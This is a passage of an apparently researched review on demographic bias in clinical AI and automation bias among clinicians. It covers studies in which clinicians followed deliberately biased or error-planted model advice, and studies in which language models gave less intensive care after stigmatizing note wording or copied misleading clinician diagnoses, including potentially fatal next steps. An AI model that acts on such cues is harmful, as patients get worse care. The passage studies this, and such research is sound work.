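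The gap also depended on the nurse's sex, which was one of the model's inputs. The model's bias against female patients appeared almost entirely in the records of female nurses, a pattern that random errors would be unlikely to produce. Young and Matthews describe a similar result in an experiment on back pain, where only female clinicians gave female patients higher ratings for mental-health referral than they gave male patients. Neither study explains why the difference depended on the clinician's sex.

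In the Boston data, a model retrained without any mention of sex rated men and women almost identically on average, and predicted the staff's ratings as well as before. That differs from the earlier finding that models trained on notes without race still reproduced racial differences in treatment. The researchers did not repeat the test in Bordeaux.

Guerra-Adames and colleagues call their work a feasibility study and say it does not establish how nurses behave at the bedside. The average difference between the two versions of a patient was only 0.011 points on the five-level scale. To confirm the bias, clinicians would have to rate the original and rewritten notes without knowing which was which.

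### Physicians and chatbots on the same cases

Kim, Cai and colleagues (2023) directly compared the answers of physicians and chatbots in *Assessing Biases in Medical Decisions via Clinician and AI Chatbot Responses*. They took 19 cases that earlier studies had used to look for bias in clinicians. In May 2023, they gave these to GPT-4 and Google's Bard, with the patient's race, sex or social status changed.

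In a case of possible heart disease, about 40 percent of physicians thought the disease was very likely when the patient was a Black man, and 30 percent when he was a white man. One chatbot called heart disease likely in Black men, white men and white women, but unlikely in Black women and in Hispanic men and women. When asked about thrombolysis, a treatment that dissolves blood clots, it gave a clear yes only for the white man.

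The clinicians' figures for thrombolysis are hard to interpret. The paper reports that 114 of 220 recommended it for Black men (52 percent) and 106 of 220 for white men (48 percent). The two counts add up to 220, so they may show how a single group of 220 divided rather than two separate treatment rates.

Clinicians and chatbots showed a similar gap between the sexes in a case of severe acne. About 43 percent of clinicians recommended the drug isotretinoin for a man, and about a quarter recommended it for a woman. Both chatbots ranked it first for the man but not for the woman. Isotretinoin can cause birth defects, which may explain some of the caution with women, although Kim and colleagues chose cases in which the standard of care was not supposed to depend on the patient's sex.

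The researchers kept only the chatbots' first answer to each version, so some of the differences could come from chatbots answering the same question differently each time. The study shows that chatbots' answers can vary between patients, but not whether these differences are larger than the clinicians'.

Ito, Kadomatsu and colleagues (2023) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4*. They gave 45 standard cases to GPT-4 and three physicians. GPT-4 diagnosed 44 correctly and the physicians' consensus was right in 41, while both chose the correct level of urgency in 30. The researchers then added a sentence such as "Notice that the patient in the vignette is Black" and ran GPT-4 again. It diagnosed every case correctly for all four racial and ethnic groups. Its urgency ratings were correct in 30 cases for white and Asian patients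 and 28 for Black and Hispanic patients, but the difference was not significant.

GPT-4 diagnosed these textbook cases so well that a gap between races had little room to appear. The urgency ratings left more room, but they were unstable: when Ito and colleagues ran the same questions three times, the rating stayed the same in only 36 of the 45 cases. A difference of two cases could easily be noise, and a moderate bias could easily have been missed. The study measured the physicians' accuracy but not their gap between races, because they never saw versions of the cases with different races.

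A more recent review, *Leveraging chatbots for enhanced decision-making*, cites work in which chatbots avoided biases about gender and social status that primary care physicians sometimes show. It adds that biased training data would produce biased decisions. None of these direct comparisons includes a leading model of late 2026.

### Why many experiments find no average bias

Reviews of research seem to differ on how consistently clinicians show bias. *Implicit bias in healthcare professionals*, a 2017 review, found some kind of bias in 20 of 25 studies of how clinicians responded to different kinds of patients. It counted as bias any difference in diagnosis, treatment, tests ordered or the number of questions asked, so some studies had several chances to find a difference.

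Other reviews examine whether clinicians' *implicit bias* predicts how they treat patients. Psychologists usually measure it with the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people pair faces of different races with good and bad words. *A decade of studying implicit racial/ethnic bias in healthcare providers* covers 14 studies that looked for this link using vignettes or simulated patients. Six found that clinicians with higher scores treated or judged patients less equally, and eight found no significant link. Those eight studies don't rule out clinician bias, because clinicians could treat two groups unequally even if the test failed to show which of them did so.

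Some experiments found almost no difference in clinical decisions by patients' race or ethnicity. In *Ethnic bias and clinical decision-making among New Zealand medical students*, students favored New Zealand Europeans over Māori on tests of attitudes. But only two of 35 statistical tests on their clinical decisions were significant, and chance alone would produce one or two. In *Initial evaluation of an intervention to address provider implicit bias*, a pilot study on pain from sickle cell disease, a virtual patient's race had no effect on how clinicians rated treatment plans.

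Small samples could explain some of these results. Suppose a quarter of clinicians treat group B 20 percentage points less often than group A, and the rest treat both equally. The average gap is then 5 percentage points. If each clinician sees one patient and about half of patients get the treatment, a study needs about 1,570 clinicians per patient group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that gap, which is many more than most experiments include.

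Clinicians may also behave better when they know they are being studied. Fiscella, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Is physician implicit bias associated with differences in care by patient race*, avoided much of this problem by sending actors into real clinics. The 90 physicians had agreed to unannounced visits but did not know when the actors would come or that the study was about race. The actors, some Black and some white, said they had lung cancer that had spread to their bones and that their painkillers were not working. Physicians identified the actor in only 15 percent of visits. They prescribed an opioid in 78 percent of visits by white actors and 70 percent by Black actors.

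Physicians who scored high on a version of the Implicit Association Test prescribed opioids more often to white actors, while those who scored low prescribed them more often to Black actors. This difference was statistically significant, but Fiscella and colleagues had not validated their version of the test and did not correct for the number of outcomes they examined.

They suggest that vignettes encourage careful reasoning, while busy clinics leave more room for habit. That may be part of the explanation but can't be all of it, because Centola's clinicians treated the two patients differently even though they knew they were in a study, had time to reconsider and earned $30 only for the right answer.

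Stating the patient's race openly may have a similar effect. Hoffman's trainees each read about one Black and one white patient, with race written into both cases, so some may have guessed the study's purpose and compensated. Centola's clinicians each saw only one patient, so they had no second patient to compare. This could explain why only Centola's study found an average gap, but the two studies also differed in the illness, the decision and the participants' experience.

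Clinicians may not be biased in some decisions. Fiscella's group expected physicians to ask Black and white actors routine questions about their pain equally thoroughly, and they did, regardless of the physicians' test scores. *Unconscious Bias among Health Professionals* describes an experiment in which a patient's weight and sex did not affect doctors' treatment decisions, although doctors expected obese men to follow instructions less well. It is harder to believe that clinicians are unbiased in general. *What factors fuel racial bias in pain perception and treatment?*, an analysis of 40 experiments with 6,252 people, found that both Black and white participants saw pain less readily on Black faces. It does not describe the participants as clinicians, but medical training would have to remove this tendency completely for clinicians to be free of it.

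The best-supported explanation is that clinicians differ from one another. *The use of experimental vignette studies to identify drivers of variations* describes a study that analyzed each nurse's decisions separately. Only a minority let nonmedical facts about the patient affect their decisions, but the effect was strong enough to change the group's average. In Hoffman's and Fiscella's results, clinicians differed even in the direction of their bias, with some favoring white patients and others favoring Black patients.

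This variation can also hide a model's effect. Suppose Hoffman's trainees consulted a model with no gap and gave its pain ratings a weight of 0.4. The gap would shrink from 0.45 to 0.27 points for a trainee with many false beliefs, and from −0.48 to −0.29 for a trainee with few. Both would treat patients more equally, but the average gap would be close to zero before and after, so a trial that reported only the average would show no effect.

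## Whether clinicians follow biased advice

A model's gap affects patients only to the extent that clinicians act on its advice. The weight *w* in the averaging formula represents that extent. The most direct way to measure *w* is to bias a model on purpose, show its advice to some clinicians and not to others, and compare their decisions.

### A choice between police and medical help

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested whether people follow biased advice. They recruited 438 clinicians from American and Canadian hospitals, and 516 non-experts through social media and university email lists. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline, all about men having mental health emergencies, and decided whether to send medical help or call the police. The researchers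 told participants to call the police only if they thought the man might become violent. Both mistakes are dangerous, since a violent man could injure a medical crew, and a police response could endanger a man who is only ill.

The researchers assigned each man's race and religion at random, so the same call could be about a white man for one participant and a Black man for another. The summaries stated the man's race explicitly. They mentioned his religion only if he was Muslim, and then only in passing, for example as his reason for not drinking.

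The advice came from GPT-2, the early language model that the researchers had biased with 2,000 short sentences. The biased version suggested calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men, while an unbiased version suggested it equally often for every group. The researchers worded the advice in two ways. *Prescriptive* advice recommended an action, as in "our model thinks you should call for police help". *Descriptive* advice only flagged the call for risk of violence. The flag appeared in exactly the cases where the prescriptive advice would have recommended calling the police, so both wordings carried the same information and the same bias.

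Adam and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio of 1 means that race made no difference. If clinicians called the police for 30 percent of white men, the odds would be 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. An odds ratio of 1.54 would raise the odds to 0.66 for Black men in the same situations. Clinicians would then call the police for about 40 percent of Black men.

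| Advice the clinicians saw | Clinicians | Odds ratio, African-American vs. white | Odds ratio, Muslim vs. religion not mentioned | Odds ratio, model suggested police vs. did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102 | 0.84 | 0.85 | |
| Unbiased recommendation | 87 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 2.74 |
| Biased recommendation | 90 | 1.54 | 1.49 | 2.82 |
| Unbiased flag | 80 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.57 |
| Biased flag | 79 | 1.12 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

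Without advice, clinicians showed no significant bias against African-American or Muslim men. When they received biased recommendations, their odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary didn't mention. Neither gap appeared when they received the biased flag instead.

The bias spread because clinicians followed the biased model's recommendations about as readily as the unbiased model's (odds ratios of 2.82 and 2.74 in the last column). They seem either not to have noticed the bias or not to have discounted it. An odds ratio of 2.82 would raise a 30 percent chance of calling the police to about 55 percent. Suppose a biased model recommends calling the police for 60 percent of Black men and 20 percent of white men. Clinicians who call the police in 55 percent of cases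 with that recommendation and 30 percent without it will call them for 45 percent of the Black men and 35 percent of the white men. The model's 40-point gap thus produces a 10-point gap in the decisions of clinicians who previously treated both groups alike. The odds ratio between the two groups in this invented example is 1.52, close to the real one.

The clinicians' own gap (*H*) was about zero, the model's gap (*M*) was large, and the gap when clinicians used the model fell in between. This is amplification, and it did not require the clinicians to be prejudiced. But the effect could be much smaller or larger than the estimate, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio for Black men runs from 1.06 to 2.25. If clinicians called the police for 30 percent of white men, that range would correspond to calling them for 31 to 49 percent of Black men.

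The clinicians may also have been more biased than they appeared. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that stating race and religion in the text may not trigger implicit bias the way a name, accent or photograph might. The decision also isn't strictly medical, though they compare it to choices clinicians face with potentially violent patients, such as whether to use restraints or call hospital guards.

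### Why a flag had less influence than a recommendation

Adam and colleagues think that prescriptive advice encouraged blind acceptance, while flags gave people enough "leeway" to correct the model's mistakes. A clinician who sees a flag for risk of violence still has to decide whether the risk justifies calling the police. Clinicians still responded to unbiased flags, which raised their odds of calling the police by a factor of 1.57, but biased flags had no significant effect.

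It is less clear why clinicians used one model's flags and not the other's. The biased model suggested calling the police more often overall, and the researchers tentatively propose that clinicians found this unreasonable. If so, the flag would give no protection against a biased model that raises a normal number of alarms. Suppose an unbiased model flags 40 of 100 white men and 40 of 100 Black men. A biased model that flags 40 and 70 raises 30 extra alarms, which clinicians might notice. Another that flags 25 and 55 has the same gap between the races but raises 80 alarms in total, as many as the unbiased model.

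The evidence for the flag is also weaker for race than for religion. Two odds ratios don't necessarily differ just because one is significant and the other isn't, so they need to be compared directly. Calculated from the published confidence intervals, the *p*-value is about 0.03 for the difference between 1.49 and 0.79 for Muslim men, but about 0.25 for the difference between 1.54 and 1.12 for African-American men. The second difference could easily be chance. Clinicians clearly followed the biased flag less than the biased recommendation (*p* below 0.001), so we would expect a smaller racial gap with the flag, but the study was too small to confirm it.

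A flag also reduces the influence of good advice. For clinicians, the odds ratio for following the unbiased model fell from 2.74 with recommendations to 1.57 with flags. Non-experts did not significantly follow flags from either model, so flags removed the effect of the model's bias on them by removing most of the model's influence. The averaging formula implies that reducing a model's influence helps patients only if the model is more biased than the clinician. In contrast to the non-experts, Centola's clinicians did respond to a descriptive number, their colleagues' average estimate of the risk to a Black woman with chest pain, and they treated her more fairly as a result.

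How far this applies to a clinical language model depends on what the clinician asks it. A request for the best treatment invites a prescriptive answer, while a chart summary, such as Scout's, is descriptive. But Adam's participants read the same call summary that the model was given, so they could overrule a bad flag. A clinician who reads only the model's summary of a long chart doesn't have the source information needed to do that.

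### Predictions biased by age, weight and an image filter

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested how biased advice affects clinicians' diagnoses. They showed 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, a sudden loss of adequate lung function. Each vignette included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term narrowing of the airways.

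The clinicians assessed two patients without AI and six with it. The AI was an image model, not a language model, and it scored each of the three diagnoses from 0 to 100. Its predictions were standard for three patients and systematically biased for the other three. The trial's registry entry, reproduced in BiotechHunter's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, describes three versions of the bias. The model always gave a high score for pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older, for heart failure if the patient's body mass index was 30 or more (the usual threshold for obesity), or for COPD if the researchers had applied a particular filter to the X-ray. None of the biases depended on race or sex.

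| Predictions the clinicians saw | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | |
| Standard | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, almost four times the 2.9-point gain from standard predictions. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy could easily overlook this loss. If a tenth of its patients triggered the bias and the rest got standard predictions, average accuracy would rise by about 1.5 points (0.9 × 2.9 − 0.1 × 11.3), even though patients in the affected tenth would be worse off than before. If the clinicians had been equally accurate for everyone to begin with, their accuracy would now be about 14 points lower for the affected tenth than for the rest.

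Jenna Wiens, one of the senior researchers, described how the same thing could happen with sex. If doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women, a model trained on their records could learn that women are at lower risk. Clinicians who relied on it "could amplify existing bias", she said in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The trial supports the second part of her argument, that clinicians act on predictions distorted by a patient's characteristics. It did not test sex or race, which clinicians may be more alert to than age or weight. Dermatology experiments come closer to testing this because they compare accuracy between skin tones.

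The result also complicates the case for descriptive advice. Adam and colleagues consider risk scores similar to their flags because neither recommends an action, yet biased scores led clinicians in Jabbour's study to wrong diagnoses. One possible reason is that a high pneumonia score directly answers the question the clinicians faced, whereas a flag for violence leaves open whether to call the police. If so, advice can be hard to overrule even when it doesn't recommend an action.

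Half of the clinicians also got explanations, which were heatmaps marking the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the prediction. These recovered only 2.3 of the lost points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may not have helped at all. Regulators had hoped that explanations would help clinicians catch a model's errors. Some heatmaps highlighted something plainly irrelevant to the lungs, such as the low bone density of a patient over 80. Jabbour noted that a clinician has to understand both what the explanation shows and what it implies about the model. Few people would work out from a highlighted bone that the model was diagnosing pneumonia based on age.

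Heatmaps also added little in a study of 35 neurosurgeons described in the systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026). The neurosurgeons' accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent when they saw an AI's prediction, and to 88.5 percent when they also saw a heatmap. Of the decisions they changed because of the heatmap, 31 percent were changes for the worse.

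Language models give explanations in sentences, which are easier to understand than a heatmap but may also be more persuasive. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, raises the concern that fluent, assured prose makes an answer sound more certain than is justified, and so makes automation bias more likely. The review found no study that had tested this directly.

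### Planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) tested GPT-4o, a language model that doctors use. Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional sources. Half saw the original recommendations, while the rest saw versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

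Using the AI was optional, and about 70 percent of the participating physicians in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of research for doctors. Three physicians who did not know which group a participant was in scored the answers, giving credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next diagnostic steps. Participants who saw the original advice averaged 84.9 percent, and those who saw the altered advice averaged 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points. The top diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases in the first group and 76.1 percent in the second.

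Only three of the altered group's six cases contained errors. If those physicians did as well as the other group on the three cases without errors, their adjusted loss on the three with errors was about 28 points.

The trial had no group that worked without AI, so some of the 28-point gap may reflect the benefit of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. Suppose physicians would have scored 75 percent without AI, 85 with good advice and 57 with bad advice. Good advice would then account for 10 of the 28 points, and bad advice for the other 18. Jabbour's trial did include cases without AI, so it provides better evidence that clinicians perform worse with bad advice than with none.

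Qazi's trial shows that physicians often fail to correct a language model's errors even when they have training, other sources and the freedom to ignore its advice. If a model makes more mistakes about one group, some of those extra mistakes should therefore reach that group's patients. The trial did not measure demographic bias, because the planted errors were unrelated to the patient's race, sex or any other characteristic.

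Suppose a model's advice is wrong for 10 percent of patients in group A and 20 percent in group B, and each wrong answer lowers the physician's score by 28 points, as above. Physicians' average score then falls by 2.8 points for group A and 5.6 for group B, so a ten-point gap in the model's accuracy leads to a gap of about three points in the physicians' scores. This rough estimate assumes that physicians catch the model's mistakes equally often for both groups, which the trial did not examine.

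Physicians in real clinics may follow a model less closely. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a randomized trial of a chatbot called PreA. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the notes of physicians who had PreA's help from the notes of those who did not, and it did little better than guessing. Diagnoses, tests and treatment plans also did not differ significantly between the two groups. The researchers take this as evidence that physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's output.

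But nobody planted errors in PreA's output. If its suggestions mostly matched what the physicians would have decided without it, their notes would look much the same whether they followed the suggestions or ignored them. Clinicians could also rely on advice more in real clinics than in experiments. In an editorial on Jabbour's trial, Rohan Khera of Yale and his co-authors warned that the time pressure many clinicians face would probably compound the errors, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

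### Whether expertise protects

Clinical experience did not reliably protect Adam's participants from biased advice. With biased recommendations, the odds ratio for African-American men was 1.54 for clinicians and 1.55 for non-experts. For Muslim men it was 1.49 for clinicians and 1.72 for non-experts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is a weak test of expertise, though, because few clinicians are experts in judging from a written summary whether a stranger will become violent.

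*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. With each mammogram, they showed the radiologists a rating that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI's rating was right | Correct when the AI's rating was wrong |
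|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to overrule a wrong AI rating, but they still erred in more than half of those cases, either by following the AI or by making a different mistake. The AI's first ten ratings were all correct, which may have made the radiologists trust it more than they would trust a familiar tool with known faults. But a tool that is usually right builds the same kind of trust over months of use.

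Expertise protects clinicians against biased advice only within their own field, and many of the questions they ask OpenEvidence fall outside it. A cardiologist asking about a skin disease may respond to biased advice more like the inexperienced radiologists than the experienced ones.

### Whether training or awareness protects

Qazi's trial shows that a model's errors can still mislead physicians after a 20-hour course. The course may have helped, but the trial can't show whether it did, because every participant had taken it. A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), suggests that trained physicians catch more errors when they are also warned about particular answers. In it, 72 AI-trained physicians received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's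 general accuracy on a benchmark, plus a numerical rating and a traffic-light color for each recommendation, which the researchers derived from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half.

Many clinicians may not know that AI can be systematically biased by patients' demographics. Two-thirds of those in Jabbour's trial didn't, AuntMinnie reports, which may explain part of the drop in accuracy. But a clinician who knows that some models are biased still can't tell from that which answer is biased, because they seldom see the model's advice for an otherwise identical patient. Even over the eight cases that Adam's participants saw, a pattern would have been hard to spot.

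Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people follow biased AI advice in hiring. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, they asked 528 people to choose three of five job applicants to interview. Four applicants were equally qualified, two of them white and two from another racial group, and the fifth was unqualified. Without AI, or with even-handed recommendations, people favored white and nonwhite applicants at similar rates. When a simulated AI recommended only applicants from one racial group for high-status jobs, people favored that group about 90 percent of the time, whichever group it was.

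Hiring experience, familiarity with AI, explicit beliefs about race and scores on an implicit bias test did not noticeably change how people responded to the AI's recommendations. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor were 44.6 percentage points less likely to favor white applicants for high-status jobs when the AI recommended only nonwhite applicants than when there was no AI. People's opinion of a tool is therefore an unreliable guide to how much it influences them.

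These rates are probably higher than they would be in medicine. When four applicants are equally good, following the AI doesn't mean choosing a worse one, so its recommendation can work as a tiebreaker. A patient's symptoms usually favor one decision over another, which gives a clinician a reason to resist bad advice. Clinicians are most likely to adopt a model's bias in close decisions, such as whether to order one more scan. The experiment also can't show whether the AI's influence persisted after it was gone, because the trial without AI always came first.

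Taking the implicit bias test before choosing applicants, as some workplace training requires, had an uncertain effect. The University of Washington, where most of the researchers work, announced that bias dropped 13 percent among people who took the test first. In the paper, the order of the tasks affected how people treated high- and low-status jobs overall, but none of the individual comparisons behind the 13 percent was statistically significant. The drop was also measured in people's choices across all conditions, with and without AI, so it is not good evidence that the test helped anyone resist a biased model.

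## Whether the model adopts the clinician's slant

In the experiments with planted bias, the researchers fixed the model's advice in advance, but in ordinary use clinicians write much of what the model reads, so their bias can change its advice. That bias can enter through the wording of the patient's record, which a colleague often wrote, or through an opinion typed into the prompt, such as "this is probably anxiety".

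### How a note affects the next doctor

In a 2018 experiment at Johns Hopkins, Anna Goddu, Mary Catherine Beach and their colleagues tested whether the wording of a note changes how the next doctor treats the patient. They randomly assigned 413 medical students and residents to read a neutral or a stigmatizing version of a note about a 28-year-old Black man in an emergency department. He had sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes attacks of severe pain. In one example from Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Words Matter* (2018), the neutral note reads "He is in obvious distress", and the stigmatizing one reads "He appears to be in distress".

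Trainees averaged 20.3 on a 7-to-35 scale of attitudes toward the patient after reading the stigmatizing note and 25.1 after the neutral one. Residents also chose his pain treatment, and their choices averaged 4.7 on a 2-to-7 scale of intensity after the stigmatizing note and 5.3 after the neutral one, according to the journal's correction to the paper. Johns Hopkins Medicine reports that even trainees who recognized the language as stigmatizing tended to treat his pain less aggressively.

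The two notes differed in about 20 places, so a typical note probably has a smaller effect. They also contained slightly different information. The neutral version said that the patient had eight to ten pain crises a year and typically needed opioids for them. The other version called him "narcotic dependent and in our ED frequently". Some residents may have given him less pain relief because they didn't know why he came so often.

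### The same test on nine models

Beach also helped run a similar experiment on language models. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all released before the leading models of late 2026. Clinical experts wrote neutral notes about four patients: one with sickle cell disease, one with obesity and knee pain, one with cirrhosis (severe scarring of the liver), and one with symptoms of fibromyalgia, a condition of widespread pain that no laboratory test can confirm.

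The researchers then replaced up to 21 words, phrases or sentences in each note with stigmatizing ones. Seven expressed doubt, seven blamed the patient and seven belittled him or her. In the cirrhosis case, for example, a patient who "has remained abstinent from alcohol" became one who "claims to have remained abstinent". Vital signs and laboratory results stayed the same.

For each note, the model chose one of four treatments. In the cirrhosis case, the least intensive option, worth 0 points, was to remind the patient to follow medical advice. The two intermediate options, worth 50 points each, added either a hospital stay to drain excess fluid or a referral for a possible liver transplant. The most intensive option, worth 100 points, added both. If the model chose the most intensive option in 60 of 100 answers and an intermediate one in the other 40, the average score would be 80. If stigmatizing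 language changed this to 40 most intensive, 50 intermediate and 10 least intensive, the average would fall to 65.

Each note came in 15 wordings, from neutral to one with all 21 changes, and each wording came in 128 versions with different names, ages, sexes and, for most conditions, races. That made 1,920 questions per model for each condition, or 69,120 in total.

All nine models tended to recommend less intensive care when given stigmatizing notes. A single stigmatizing sentence shifted their decisions significantly, and the effect grew as the researchers added more. Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 changed their treatment decisions most and GLM-5.0 least. DeepSeek-V3.1 also had the largest gap against women in Young and Matthews's triage audit.

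The wording affected decisions far more than the patient's name, age, sex or race did. Huang and colleagues compared the effects on treatment with a statistic called Cramér's *V*,

*V* = √(*χ*² / (*nk*)).

*χ*² measures how far the answers differ from what we would expect if the wording had no effect, *n* is the number of answers, and *k* is the smaller of the number of wordings and the number of options, minus one. *V* ranges from 0, when the wording has no effect, to 1, when it completely determines the answer. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since a heavily stigmatizing note changes many sentences while a change of race alters a word and perhaps a name. But the result fits the earlier evidence that models show less bias when race is stated openly than when it is suggested by indirect cues such as dialect.

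The models also filled in a questionnaire about their attitudes toward the patient, and scores fell for every model and every condition. Four of the ten items are about how likely the patient is to exaggerate discomfort, ignore medical advice, abuse drugs or manipulate clinicians. The stigmatizing notes largely contain the answers, so the lower scores are weaker evidence of bias than they seem. The scores could still matter if a hospital uses the model to write messages to patients.

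### Whether the models were wrong to change their answers

A doctor's doubts about a patient can be evidence. A physician who writes that a patient "claims" to have stopped drinking may have smelled alcohol on his breath, and that would matter for a liver transplant. The notes also differed in a few facts. In the sickle cell case, the patient "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" in the neutral note and "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" in the stigmatizing one. A reader could reasonably respond to the change from "sometimes" to "frequently".

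The pattern of results fits this explanation fairly well. Of the three kinds of language, doubt had the strongest effect on treatment. Decisions changed most for fibromyalgia, where a doctor depends heavily on the patient's own account. A model would behave this way if it treated the writer's doubt as information about the symptoms or if it had learned to dismiss patients whom doctors disbelieve, and the experiment can't show which is true.

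A model that reads the word "claims" in a patient's note cannot check whether the doctor had good reason to doubt the patient. If clinicians use the word without good reason more often about Black patients than about other patients with the same history, the model's advice will be unfairly less favorable to Black patients, even if it ignores race.

The size of the racial gap this creates depends on how often such language appears in each group's notes. Suppose one stigmatizing sentence lowers a model's referral rate by 20 percentage points and appears in the notes of 5 percent of white patients and 12 percent of Black patients, a difference similar to the one Sun's group found. The model's overall referral rate would then fall by 20 × (0.12 − 0.05), or 1.4, percentage points more for Black patients than for white patients. This average gap is small even though the harm to patients with that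 sentence in their notes is large.

The gap could be larger for a model that reads a patient's whole chart. If 3 percent of notes about white patients and 4 percent of notes about Black patients contained a stigmatizing sentence, and those notes were spread randomly among the patients in each group, a chart of 40 notes would contain at least one such sentence for about 70 percent of white patients and 80 percent of Black patients. In real charts, these sentences probably cluster in the notes of particular patients, which would make the difference smaller.

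AI tools that listen to appointments can also draft the notes. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared these drafts with the versions clinicians approved. Words from a list of stigmatizing terms appeared in 21.4 percent of the drafted sections and 24.0 percent of the final ones, so clinicians added more of these words than they removed.

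### What reasoning and rewriting changed

Huang and colleagues ran the main experiment with the models' step-by-step reasoning off or at the minimum, then increased it for the model with the largest treatment effect in each condition. More reasoning reduced the effect but did not remove it, and it helped much less when the note contained many stigmatizing phrases. For Gemini and the cirrhosis case, the benefit almost disappeared.

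Huang and colleagues also asked each of these models to rewrite the note in neutral language before making a decision. This worked less well than reasoning, and they attribute the difference to the models' difficulty in recognizing stigmatizing language. Another reason may be that the note leaves out relevant facts. A model can reword "in our ED frequently" more politely, but it can't learn from that phrase that the patient has eight to ten crises a year.

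The exact size of the effects depends on which options the model is given. *Beyond Binary Audits* (2026) reports that adding or removing choices changes how often models prescribe opioids, partly because they tend to choose an intermediate option when there is one. A doctor who asks an open question might get advice that changes by more or less than these scores suggest.

It is also unclear whether models are more sensitive to stigmatizing language than doctors are. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) found that changes in a patient's gender or in the style of the text affected models' treatment advice more than human readers'. But those were mostly surface changes, whereas the language in the Johns Hopkins notes did affect human readers. Huang's sickle cell note closely follows the 2018 one and offers the same four painkillers, so researchers could easily give models and doctors identical notes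 and score their answers in the same way.

### A diagnosis typed into the prompt

Clinicians can also influence a model by telling it what they think. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured this effect with 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They tested eight models, most at several reasoning settings, for 21 configurations in total.

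Each configuration worked on each case 20 times under three conditions. In the first, it received only the case. In the second, it also received an expert's list of sensible next steps and possible diagnoses, including the correct one. In the third, the researchers made the list misleading by removing the correct diagnosis and replacing the next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might suggest. The researchers told the model in the prompt to do its own analysis and not to mimic the clinician.

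The models' answers moved toward the clinician's. Their diagnoses shared at least three items with the expert's list in 65.8 percent of runs when they were not given the list, and in 93.5 percent when they were. For next steps, the share of runs with that much overlap rose from 20.3 to 53.8 percent.

The expert's input raised the share of runs that listed the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, with significant gains in all 21 configurations. The misleading input lowered it by an average of 5.4 points, with significant losses in 14. GPT-4o, the oldest OpenAI model in the test, lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points with reasoning switched off but only 1.7 to 4.4 at higher reasoning settings, although more reasoning did not consistently help Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro.

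The models also repeated misleading next steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal. GPT-4o repeated 78 percent of these steps in at least one of its 20 runs, compared with 26 percent for GPT-5 and 11 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, both at their high reasoning settings.

Most of these clinicians were simulated, and their lists were tidier than those a busy doctor would type. The cases were also unusually difficult. But when Lopez and colleagues gave GPT-4o the diagnoses that real doctors had entered in an earlier trial, the overlap grew even more, with the share of runs with at least three shared diagnoses rising from 8.3 to 79.4 percent.

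Everett, Bunning, Rodman and colleagues ran that trial and reported it in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Seventy doctors used a version of GPT-4 that was supposed to assess each case independently. Some entered their own diagnoses before seeing the model's list, and others saw the list first. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the model's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48 percent of cases when the doctor went first, but in only 3 percent when the model did. The researchers made this comparison after the trial, and the sample is small, but the difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

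### Why a steered model can look more accurate and help less

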